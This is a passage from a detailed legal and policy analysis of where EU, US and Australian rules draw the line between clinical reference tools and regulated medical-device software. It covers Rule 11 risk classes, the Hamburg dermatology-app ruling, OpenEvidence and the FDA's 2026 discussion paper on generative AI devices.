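The second part therefore matters mainly for software that only monitors. Software for continuous surveillance in intensive care is Class IIb, and software for readings at a routine check-up or at home is Class IIa.

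Read literally, the exceptions in the first part would also apply very widely, since many ordinary medical decisions may cause death if they go badly enough. The MDCG narrows them by considering whether decisions based on incorrect information from the software are "reasonably likely" to have such effects, a condition that is not in the rule.

### The international risk table

To help makers apply the first part, the MDCG borrows a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The IMDRF published its framework in 2014. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's information to the decision:

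| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

Under the IMDRF's definitions, software *drives* management if its information will guide the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency or helping with a diagnosis. It *informs* management if its information will not trigger immediate or near-term action, for example by listing treatment options or gathering facts about a disease.

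Suppose a company sells three programs for melanoma, a skin cancer that can be fatal. The first uses the details of a confirmed melanoma to rank published treatments. It informs the management of a critical disease, so it belongs in Class IIa, like the MDCG's example of a program that ranks chemotherapy. The second sorts photographs of moles so that the dermatologist sees the most suspicious ones first. It drives management, so it belongs in Class IIb. The third diagnoses melanoma from a photograph of a mole. It belongs in Class III, where the MDCG places image software for diagnosing this cancer. If the company adapted the third program to diagnose a mild rash, the new version would be in Class IIa.

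The table seems to put the treatment ranking in too low a risk class. A doctor may choose a drug from the list the same day, which is near-term action, and a poor choice could shorten the patient's life. There is a case for Class III under the wording of Rule 11.

The number of options software gives may affect its risk class in Europe, although it doesn't affect whether the software is a device. COCIR points out that the IMDRF's definition of informing refers to providing options, whereas much software gives a single conclusion. A strict official could therefore decide that a program naming one melanoma drug drives management rather than informing it, and move the program from Class IIa to Class IIb. COCIR also notes that makers can influence the classification by writing "informing" into the statement of intended purpose.

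When several rules fit a product's intended purpose, the strictest one applies. A language model that a company sells for diagnosing any condition would diagnose strokes as well as colds, so it would belong in Class III. The company could avoid this classification by excluding critical conditions from the stated purpose, but it would then have to keep the model within that limit.

### What is left in Class I

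The MDCG gives two examples of software that stays in Class I. One is an app that helps people conceive by calculating fertile days from body temperature and menstruation dates. The other turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating. Software that makes a similar fertility calculation for contraception is in Class IIb, because a separate rule covers that purpose.

Neither app resembles a clinical recommender. The table has no Class I, and six of its nine cells are Class IIa. The IMDRF had four risk categories, but the MDCG puts the lowest two together in Class IIa. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical device software in Class I. Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, reports that the rule has raised the class even of most apps that help patients manage their own conditions.

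European rules have no intermediate category between a reference tool and a regulated recommender. A publisher that adds a check of the patient's kidney function to its dosing page immediately needs an outside assessment, whereas in Australia a simple tool of that kind might qualify for an exemption.

### The Hamburg dermatology case

German courts have had to decide whether software "provides" information if it only passes on what a patient has sent. The case concerned an online dermatology app that let patients photograph a skin problem, answer a questionnaire about their medical history and exchange messages with a specialist. The maker had marked the app as a Class I device, according to A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*.

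A competitor argued that the app belonged at least in Class IIa and applied for an interim injunction, according to the law firm CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*. DocCheck, a German medical website, identified the companies as OnlineDoctor and Dermanostic and suspected that device law was being used to fight unwelcome competition.

On 10 January 2024, the Regional Court of Hamburg found that the app did not belong in Class IIa or higher, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The Higher Regional Court disagreed on 20 June 2024. It ruled that the company could not offer the app for its stated purpose, the "asynchronous examination of skin changes", without certification in Class IIa or higher.

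According to OpenRegulatory, a company that sells services to device makers, the judges reasoned that Rule 11 covers software that provides information for diagnosis, and that it covered the app because doctors used the photographs and answers to make diagnoses. The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, a German digital health association, objected in *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen* (2024) that such software collects no data of its own and only forwards patients' data in a structured form. The association called the ruling an obstacle to digital medicine.

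OpenRegulatory mainly objects that European guidance treats telemedicine as a communication system, and that neither the court nor the defendant mentioned this. The MDCG does not consider telemedicine software a device if it only transfers and displays information for monitoring, without interpreting it.

That is a good argument for treating the app as unregulated, but the maker had made the argument difficult to use. By marking the app as a Class I device, it had accepted that the app had a medical purpose, and it had chosen an examination as that purpose. Only the class was still in dispute.

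The ruling also makes some medical sense, because the questionnaire influences what the doctor learns. If it does not ask whether a mole has bled or changed, a doctor who never meets the patient may miss a cancer. However, a paper form could leave out the same question, and paper forms are not sent to a notified body.

The company later modified the app, and the new version was not subject to the ban while the litigation continued, according to Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue*. The June 2024 judgment came in interim proceedings and does not bind courts in other countries. In Germany, Class I remains possible in principle, but authorities and courts tend to interpret the rules broadly, according to CMS's *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany*.

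Rule 11 applies only to software that already qualifies as a device, so the judgment does not turn a medical search engine into one. But if passing on a patient's photographs counts as providing information, the maker of a qualifying tool can hardly claim Class I on the ground that the tool only shows doctors text that other people wrote.

### The Commission's proposed replacement

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations. The new wording of Rule 11 is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025). It starts from Class I and lists exceptions, which use the IMDRF's terms:

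- Class III covers software for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb covers software for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, and software that drives management in a critical one.
- Class IIa covers software for a non-serious situation, software that drives management in a serious one, and software that informs management in a critical or serious one.

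Lawyers disagree about the effect. A&O Shearman thinks significantly more software could fall into Class I, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all software will stay in Class IIa or above.

The disagreement comes from the words "in a non-serious situation". COCIR takes them to cover all software for mild conditions. Since the other exceptions cover critical and serious conditions, that reading would leave nothing in Class I.

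A better reading is that the opening words of each exception refer to software that treats or diagnoses. Software that only drives or informs the management of a mild condition would then match no exception and stay in Class I. This reading fits the rest of the text, because if the opening words covered all software, a program that drives management in a critical situation would usually meet the Class III exception too. The stricter class would apply, and the separate Class IIb entry would have almost no purpose.

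Even on this reading, the reform would change only two of the nine cells in the IMDRF table, the ones for driving and informing the management of non-serious conditions. Both would move from Class IIa to Class I. A program that lists creams for a mild rash could gain from this, but one that diagnoses the rash would not.

The change would also make the boundary between driving and diagnosing more important. Today both require a notified body when the condition is mild. Under the proposal, a maker could avoid the notified body by describing its list of likely causes as an aid to diagnosis.

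COCIR would replace these terms with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. Software used in a critical situation would be in Class III without oversight and Class IIa with it. In a serious situation, it would be in Class IIb without oversight and Class IIa with it. Software for non-serious conditions would be in Class I either way. COCIR argues that officials can check oversight in practice, for example by finding out whether a professional reviews the output and can reject it before anyone acts on it.

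The proposal would help COCIR's members considerably, because a program that diagnoses melanoma for a dermatologist would drop from Class III to Class IIa. It also assumes that professionals catch the software's mistakes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one, so professional oversight should lower the class somewhat, but probably not by two classes.

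The reform is not yet law, and the present Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text and it takes effect. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their joint position on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that this position would mean fewer independent checks, though some of its members earn money from such checks.

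### From risk class to the AI Act

The risk class also determines whether software faces the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device is *high-risk* if a notified body has to assess it. This includes AI software in Class IIa or above, but not software that makers can certify themselves. High-risk systems have to meet requirements including transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

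Most AI medical devices would be high-risk because Rule 11 puts so little software in Class I, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). That label is a poor guide to how serious a wrong answer could be, since it would cover both an assistant that suggests causes of a mild rash and one that diagnoses strokes.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

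The Commission's device proposal would go further by moving the device regulations to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. In that section, the product's own law governs the assessment and only some provisions of the AI Act apply directly. The European Parliament had backed the same move in its March 2026 opening position on the Omnibus, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*.

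Supporters of the move want to spare makers two overlapping sets of requirements. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) opposes it. In its March position, the committee argues that the AI Act already simplifies matters for medical devices and that companies need further guidance and stable laws, not a new framework. The TÜV-Verband also objects to weaker AI safety requirements in the member states' position.

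If the move succeeds, Rule 11 will matter less under the AI Act, because a higher class will no longer trigger the full set of high-risk duties. If it fails, a language-model assistant for doctors in Class IIa will have to meet those duties from August 2028, as well as pass its device assessment.

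## Clinical evidence assistants under the three tests

A *clinical evidence assistant* uses a language model to answer a clinician's question briefly, drawing on and citing medical journals and guidelines. The best known is OpenEvidence, from an American company that Daniel Nadler founded in 2022. Publishers of established medical references have added similar assistants, such as Medscape AI and Dyna AI, which accompanies EBSCO's DynaMed. No regulator in the United States, Australia or the European Union appears to have ruled publicly on whether OpenEvidence is a medical device.

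A ruling would affect most American doctors. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of them use OpenEvidence, which recently reached a valuation of $15 billion. *OpenEvidence Assessment* (Paragi, 2026), a review for hospitals in Louisiana, says that in April 2026 the company was reporting daily use by more than 40% of US physicians. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. That preference doesn't show how often its answers are right.

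### From searching journals to reading the record

The OpenEvidence homepage has a box for medical questions and three buttons, according to Hughes (2026), *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. One button is for researching a topic, as in a reference tool. Another is for constructing a workup, a plan of tests to find the cause of a patient's symptoms. The third is for writing a letter that asks an insurer to approve a treatment. The company has also added a feature that transcribes visits and a phone dialler that offers decision support while the doctor talks to the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence releases AI-integrated dialer feature to expand its reach with clinicians*.

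In December 2026 the company offered every US health system and practice a free link between the assistant and its electronic patient records. It already worked with more than 500 health systems and provider groups (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). The linked version can combine guidelines and trial results with the hospital's own protocols and facts from the patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings. Six months after Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, introduced it, more than 60% of its queries used information from the record.

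An assistant can be built into a record system without reading the patient's data. UTMB (2026), a Texas medical school and hospital system, emphasises in its announcement that clinicians can open OpenEvidence from the record with their usual login and ask questions without switching applications. This is convenient, but it does not by itself tailor answers to a patient. The Cedars-Sinai figure matters more for device status because it shows that the assistant uses patients' data in most of its answers there.

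Other companies are moving in the same direction. Abridge offers more than 300 health systems an agent that connects to the patient's chart and provides decision support, according to *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026).

Doctors also enter patient data when no link exists. One US health care organisation blocked an AI decision-support tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). It acted over privacy, but the case also shows that a maker cannot assume doctors will ask only general questions.

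### What the makers disclaim

In its terms of use, OpenEvidence (2025) offers the service for "educational and informational purposes only". It says it does not intend to provide a diagnostic service or "to recommend a particular product or therapy", and it makes doctors solely responsible for evaluating the information. The terms do not cover whether the service is a medical device.

PrescriberPoint, a drug information service, uses almost the same sentence for its AI product and forbids customers from using it for clinical decision support. Medscape calls its assistant a support tool that does not replace a doctor's expertise.

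EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* state that licensed medical professionals have reviewed the information on its sites, except for output that the software generates for the user. They describe the purpose of the reviewed material as "providing you diagnostic tools and treatment options", which sounds closer to a medical purpose than anything in OpenEvidence's terms.

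OpenEvidence makes bolder claims in its advertising than in its terms. In its app listing, it quotes a cardiologist who praises its "very specific answers about specific medical fact patterns in a patient case" and compares the app to a curbside consult, in which one doctor informally asks another about a patient. Regulators consider advertising as well as disclaimers, so an endorsement like this could outweigh the word "educational".

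The disclaimers may also be a poor defence in the United States. A maker can argue that its product gives only general information, or that it qualifies for the decision-support exception. The disclaimers fit only the first argument, because the exception covers software that the maker intends to support clinical decisions. A company whose assistant draws on patients' records would do better to state that the assistant supports treatment decisions.

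OpenEvidence's warning about emergencies has a similar weakness. The company tells readers to call 911 in a life-threatening situation and not to use its content, so the warning seems to be for patients. It would not stop an emergency doctor from asking about sepsis, a use that would fail the fourth American criterion if the company intended it.

### Regulators, critics and the withdrawal from Europe

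The FDA's 2026 guidance gives no example of an assistant that answers whatever question a doctor types. The closest examples do one job each. One matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed articles, and another recommends how to use a drug for the disease in the patient's record, in line with the drug's approved labelling. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington concluded that it kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

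The Australian and European texts do not name these products, but they come closer to addressing them because the TGA bars exemptions for AI and the MDCG defines "simple search" more narrowly.

In October 2026, groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their proposal would not help a doctor whose assistant is not classed as a device, because the FDA's device rules would not apply to its maker. The doctor would still be working under terms like OpenEvidence's, which leave the user responsible.

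*Free, open and unaccountable*, an article from the publisher Elsevier, also argues that clinicians should not be the final safeguard for tools without clear governance or validation. It contrasts clinical AI that is ready for regulation with free general tools not designed for medicine. Elsevier has an interest in that contrast because it sells its own assistant, ClinicalKey AI. OpenEvidence does not fit neatly into either group because it is free to doctors but built for them from medical literature.

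In late April 2026, OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom. Its notice, reproduced in HLRnet's *OpenEvidence* (2026), cites "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and names the EU's AI Act among other rules. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* calls the withdrawal shocking but not surprising, and points out that the AI Act does not apply in the UK.

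The AI Act is probably not the whole explanation, because its strictest duties for AI in medical devices had not begun to apply in April. The Medical Device Regulation already applied, and an assistant that advises on individual patients would probably need a certificate under it. The notice does not mention device law by name, so the company's reasons remain uncertain.

This kind of product can be certified as a medical device. Prof. Valmed had device status by January 2026. A comparison page from iatroX also lists DR.INFO, a European assistant that covers drug doses and interactions, as a certified medical device, but that page is a weak source and does not give DR.INFO's risk class.

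The withdrawal is also bad for patients if OpenEvidence's answers are better than the alternatives. A European doctor who loses a specialised assistant may turn to a general chatbot, whose maker can more easily deny that it has a medical purpose. Because of the rules, the doctor would then have moved from a tool that cites medical sources to one with fewer safeguards.

In September, OpenEvidence announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to reach physicians in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*). OpenEvidence's May 2025 terms limit the content to use in the United States and to drugs legally available there. Serving physicians in Africa and Asia would require changing more than the terms, because the right antibiotic depends on which drugs a country has and which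 bacteria resist them.

### One antibiotic assistant in seven stages

An imaginary product makes the three tests easier to compare. Suppose a company builds an assistant for doctors who treat pneumonia, and a doctor uses it for a 45-year-old woman. She is otherwise healthy, is well enough to recover at home, and once had a severe reaction to penicillin. The company adds one ability at a time:

1. **Searchable textbook.** The doctor searches for "pneumonia" and opens a chapter that is the same for every reader.
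2. **Plain-language search.** The doctor asks which antibiotics suit adults with pneumonia who cannot take penicillin. A language model finds the relevant guideline passages, and the software shows them unchanged.
3. **Generated answer.** The model writes a paragraph about such adults in general and cites the guidelines.
4. **Typed case.** The doctor describes the woman, and the model writes a cited answer about her that discusses two antibiotics, doxycycline and clarithromycin.
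5. **Ranked options.** The software reads her allergies, other drugs and laboratory results from her record, then ranks the suitable antibiotics and gives its reasons.
6. **One named drug.** The software recommends doxycycline and shows no alternative.
7. **Drafted order.** The software fills in a prescription for doxycycline, with a dose and duration, for the doctor to sign.

The company sells the assistant only to doctors, excludes emergencies and images, shows the assistant's sources and describes the product accurately. The assistant uses AI from the plain-language search onwards.

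The table is a reading of the published texts, and a regulator could decide differently. "Probably" marks an uncertain result, and "unclear" marks one where the texts support either answer. Each cell gives the clause that decides the result.

| Stage | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchable textbook | Not a device: does not help assess a specific patient | Not a device: section 41BD, because it only digitises a paper resource | Not a device: step 3, simple search |
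| 2. Plain-language search | Not a device: does not help assess a specific patient | Probably not a device: section 41BD | Probably not a device: step 4, generic literature |
| 3. Generated answer | Probably not a device: general information, or criteria 2 and 4 | Unclear: section 41BD | Probably not a device: step 4, generic treatment information |
| 4. Typed case | Probably not a device: criteria 3 and 4 | Device that needs a register entry: AI fails the clinical-judgement criterion | Device: steps 4 and 5 |
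| 5. Ranked options | Probably not a device: criterion 4 | Device that needs a register entry: AI fails the clinical-judgement criterion | Device: steps 4 and 5; Class IIa under Rule 11 |
| 6. One named drug | Device: criterion 3; unclear whether the FDA would enforce the rules | Device that needs a register entry: it specifies a treatment and uses AI | Device: steps 4 and 5; unclear whether Class IIa or IIb |
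| 7. Drafted order | Probably a device: criterion 3; unclear whether the FDA would enforce the rules | Device that needs a register entry: it specifies a treatment and uses AI | Device: steps 4 and 5; unclear whether Class IIa or IIb |

### Why some results are uncertain

In Australia, the plain-language search probably falls outside regulation because the doctor still reads the original guideline and applies it. But even this is uncertain, because the TGA's example of an unregulated search app uses keywords and sets no priorities, whereas a language model chooses which passages the doctor sees.

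The generated answer is harder to classify. The TGA says its examples of unregulated tools digitise paper resources and have "no functionality beyond this". One of them, the website of cancer treatments, presents information that a doctor could find elsewhere. A paragraph that combines several guidelines may exist nowhere else, but it is still general information, and the TGA gives no example of this kind. The classification matters a great deal to the maker because the bar on AI removes the exemption, so the product would be either unregulated or subject to entry in the register.

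European officials would probably not accept the plain-language search as simple search, since it helps doctors choose treatments. It could still be excluded at the fourth step, as generic literature that does not address an individual patient. The generated answer could be excluded for the same reason, as long as it describes adults with a penicillin allergy and not the woman herself. An official might object that doctors ask such questions because of a patient in front of them, but doctors consult textbooks for the same reason, and the guidance clearly excludes textbooks.

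When a doctor types in a case and the tool ranks the options, it is uncertain under American rules whether the doctor can review the basis of the advice. In the FDA's chemotherapy example, the doctor also sees a brief summary of each study's strength, such as the number of patients and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random.

In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that could supply part of this by grading the strength of the evidence that an answer cites. It adapts GRADE, the method behind World Health Organization guidelines, and extends it to questions that no official guideline covers, according to HIT Consultant (2026). A doctor can learn from a low grade that a confidently worded paragraph rests on one small study. But the grade is another judgement by the software, so the doctor also needs to see the reasons for it.

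The FDA's request for validation studies is also hard to meet for an assistant that answers questions in every branch of medicine. Its maker can test only a sample of those questions, and a doctor could learn little from an average score about its advice on pneumonia. The company behind the pneumonia assistant, by contrast, could test it on several hundred past cases and publish the results.

The FDA's leniency towards single answers almost covers an answer that names one drug, as the agency's own antibiotic example shows. But clarithromycin might also suit the woman, so whether the leniency applies depends on how strictly the FDA interprets "clinically appropriate".

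The drafted order depends on the same policy. The FDA accepts software that uses clinical guidelines to list order options for adults with pneumonia symptoms, but it gives no example of software that drafts a single prescription. The company could probably avoid the problem by drafting separate orders for doxycycline and clarithromycin and letting the doctor choose.

In Europe, only the risk class is in doubt at the last two stages. Pneumonia that a patient can recover from at home probably counts as a serious condition but not a critical one. That would put the assistant in Class IIa, unless an official decided that naming the only drug or filling in the prescription amounts to treatment and moved it to Class IIb.

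### The change that flips the result

In Europe, the assistant becomes a device when its answer concerns the woman rather than adults in general, even if the model, the guidelines and the recommended drugs are the same. The later additions affect the risk class and the maker's other duties. For example, according to the MDCG, a maker that claims its device works with electronic health records must also comply with the European Health Data Space Regulation.

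In Australia, the assistant also becomes a device when it goes from giving general answers to answering about a typed case, if its generated answers had not already made it one. Whether it then needs an entry in the register depends on its use of AI. If the company replaced the language model with published guideline rules, the ranked options could become exempt, like the TGA's asthma module. Naming a drug would still not be exempt, because exempt software may not specify a particular treatment.

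In the United States, the assistant becomes a device when it stops offering a choice. Neither the patient's details nor the use of AI makes it one by itself. The company could also lose the exception earlier by changing something the seven stages hold constant. The assistant would fail the first criterion if it analysed the woman's chest X-ray instead of the radiologist's report, and the fourth if the company promoted it for sepsis or hid the studies behind its ranking.

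The three jurisdictions disagree most about the ranked options. In the United States, the company would probably have no device duties, including any duty to report that the software had harmed a patient. In Australia, it would have to enter the product in the register before supplying it. In Europe, it would need a certificate from a notified body. All three agree about the textbook and agree that naming one drug makes the software a device, although the FDA might not enforce the rules against such software.

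### Where the real products operate

DynaMed and Medscape began as searchable references, and their AI versions now generate answers. That puts the AI versions at least at the third stage, where an American or European maker can still argue that its product supplies general information. If doctors type in whole cases and the assistants answer them, the products also reach the fourth stage.

OpenEvidence has gone further. It advertises answers about specific cases, its workup button starts from one patient's symptoms, and its linked version uses the patient's record. On this reading, the linked version would be a device in Europe and would need to be entered in Australia's register. It is not clear from the public descriptions that it ranks treatments, so it falls somewhere between the typed case and the ranked options. The letters to insurers are drafts for a doctor to send, not prescriptions.

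Its status under American rules is harder to judge from outside. The years of blood pressure readings are probably acceptable under the first criterion if they come from separate appointments. The rest depends on whether the assistant gives options or single answers, and on how much the company discloses about its testing.

Some companies with links to patient records have sought clearance. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its platform, which lets clinicians deploy AI agents that deal directly with patients. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared software to use language models in this way. Because the agents deal with patients, UpDoc could not easily have relied on the decision-support exception.

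The imaginary company chose when to move from one stage to the next, but a doctor can move a real assistant between stages by rewording a question. "What are the options for pneumonia with a penicillin allergy?" asks for general information, while "Which one should I give her?" asks for a single drug. To stay within the American exception, a maker would have to ensure that the assistant still answers the second question with more than one option, and the experiments on GPT-4 and Llama-3 suggest that a written instruction to the model may not be enough.

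## Proposals for drawing the line differently

If a doctor can turn a general answer into a specific recommendation by rewording a question, a rule that sorts whole products will struggle with an assistant that accepts any question. Regulators, companies and scholars have suggested other approaches. A good line between reference tools and regulated recommenders should meet four requirements:

1. It should track risk, so that the software regulators examine is more likely to cause serious harm than the software they leave alone.
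2. It should be predictable, so that a developer can find out before launch which side a product falls on.
3. It should resist relabelling. A maker should not escape regulation by adding a disclaimer or rearranging a screen while the advice stays the same.
4. It should survive updates. If a new version crosses the line, somebody should be able to notice.

The American rule on photographs corresponds poorly to risk, and makers can only guess how strictly the FDA reads "clinically appropriate". None of the three qualification tests requires a maker to check whether replacing the underlying language model has made an assistant name one drug where it used to list three.

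The requirements also conflict. A rule covering "any software whose mistakes could kill a patient" would track risk well but give developers almost no guidance.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (docket FDA-2026-N-7874), contains the most detailed recent ideas. The agency proposes no policy in it and takes no position on whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

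The FDA suggests judging the risk of a function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

1. The software informs without directing, for example by giving a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
2. It directs an action, for example by strongly urging the user to seek emergency care.
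3. It takes an action under a professional's supervision.
4. It takes an action on its own.

The second axis rates the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several FDA examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, although the software only provides information in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

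The FDA also treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A sliding scale is more realistic than the distinction between lists and directives under the third decision-support criterion. A list that gives psoriasis a 97% probability is formally a set of options, but on a sliding scale it would rank close to a diagnosis.

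A chatbot may begin a conversation with general information and end it by telling the user what to do, so the FDA is considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations rather than single answers.

The FDA may place a function higher on the scale of consequences if its users cannot judge the output. This could apply to software used by patients and to software that interprets signals or laboratory samples. The agency also asks whether generalists need more protection than specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA links users' ability to judge an output to the independent-review criterion for decision support.

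However, the axes apply only to software that is already a device, so an assistant that meets the four decision-support criteria would not be placed on the grid, no matter how serious a wrong answer could be. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that hospitals and clinics use some generative tools outside its device oversight but does not explain how to recognise them. Covington adds that the agency has not matched positions on the grid to Classes I, II and III.

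Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies to reconsider if they have treated their generative tools as unregulated. That is prudent, but the FDA has not changed its decision-support policy, and new rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### Examining software like a doctor

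The FDA has traditionally relied on tests across a representative sample of a program's inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative devices. Medical boards have the same problem, since no exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA is therefore considering a *competency-based* assessment, which would test a device's general abilities and then confirm them in practice.

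The first stage, benchmarking, resembles a board exam. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The software might have to recognise an emergency, indicate when it is uncertain, calculate a dose for a patient with poor kidney function, or give a consistent answer when somebody rephrases the question. One element is whether it stays within its intended scope when users manipulate it or a long conversation drifts. Refusing too many legitimate questions also counts as a failure.

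The second stage, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice. The maker could choose among five methods, from least to most demanding:

- running the software on past patients' data;
- *shadow deployment*, in which it works in a live clinic but nobody uses its output for care;
- conversations with actors playing patients;
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
- a prospective study.

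The FDA would test the finished product rather than the language model inside it, because a company may add filters or a document library that change the answers. If a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the software with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice".

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a critique on a food and drug law blog, Lenz (2026) finds much of this familiar. Device makers already check that a product meets its specification and works for its users, and Lenz isn't sure that new names for these steps help. She sees a more serious gap in the FDA's failure to explain how to write a specification for software whose answers vary. Without a specification, a maker has no basis for setting a pass mark.

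The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that would probably earn money from building such monitoring, has wanted this since 2024, arguing that a study before sale measures one frozen version while monitoring catches later failures. Lenz notes that the FDA has described similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them, and thinks the duties after sale might need new legal powers.

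### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The main disagreements predate the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

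The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and language model developers, supports the two axes in principle but doubts that manufacturers and FDA reviewers could apply them consistently, because nobody has defined where "non-directive" ends and "action-directing" begins. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different medical fields.

The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries on the grid. If a small difference in description brings much heavier duties, manufacturers will design their products around the boundary rather than the risk. The American rule on photographs already creates such an incentive. The Chamber wants duties to grow gradually with risk, and opposes using the grid to decide a device's legal class.

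The Chamber wants the FDA to apply the statute first and the grid afterwards when deciding which software is a device. It says that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting should be enough on its own to make software a device. Australia, which bars exemptions for AI, takes nearly the opposite approach.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as identifying treatment options or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The FDA's elements already include such tasks, so the disagreement is partly about what passing would imply. A doctor who reads that an assistant is "competent" may trust it on questions it was never tested on.

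Provider groups mostly care about who is held responsible for mistakes. Vaidya reported that they want it to be the developer. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, a goal few commenters on any side would reject.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal critics doubt whether the FDA has the authority to regulate devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators. American states license doctors, so if the FDA certified software in a similar way, a state medical board might reach a different conclusion about the same product.

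Patients sent comments too. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, criticised the agency for not mentioning neurodivergent users. The FDA could add these users to its proposed tests of how well software serves different groups, which already cover dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

### Four other lines

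Together with existing law, these comments suggest four replacements for the present tests, though none of the comments supplies a complete one. The ratings in the table are judgements, explained below.

| Proposed line | Tracks risk | Predictable before launch | Resists relabelling | Survives updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any patient-specific output | Roughly | Yes for tools linked to records, no for open text boxes | Fairly well | Yes, unless users can type anything |
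| Graded score over several features | Well, if the weights are right | Poorly near the cut-off | Fairly well | Only if the maker scores each version again |
| Tested behaviour | Well, if the tests resemble real use | Yes, if makers can take the test before launch | Well | Well, with repeated testing |
| Exemption for cited answers to professionals | Poorly | Yes | Poorly | Poorly |

### A line at any patient-specific output

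European law comes closest to this line. The best argument for it is that a program like the one in *Snitem* does part of the doctor's work, whether or not doctors read the program's explanations.

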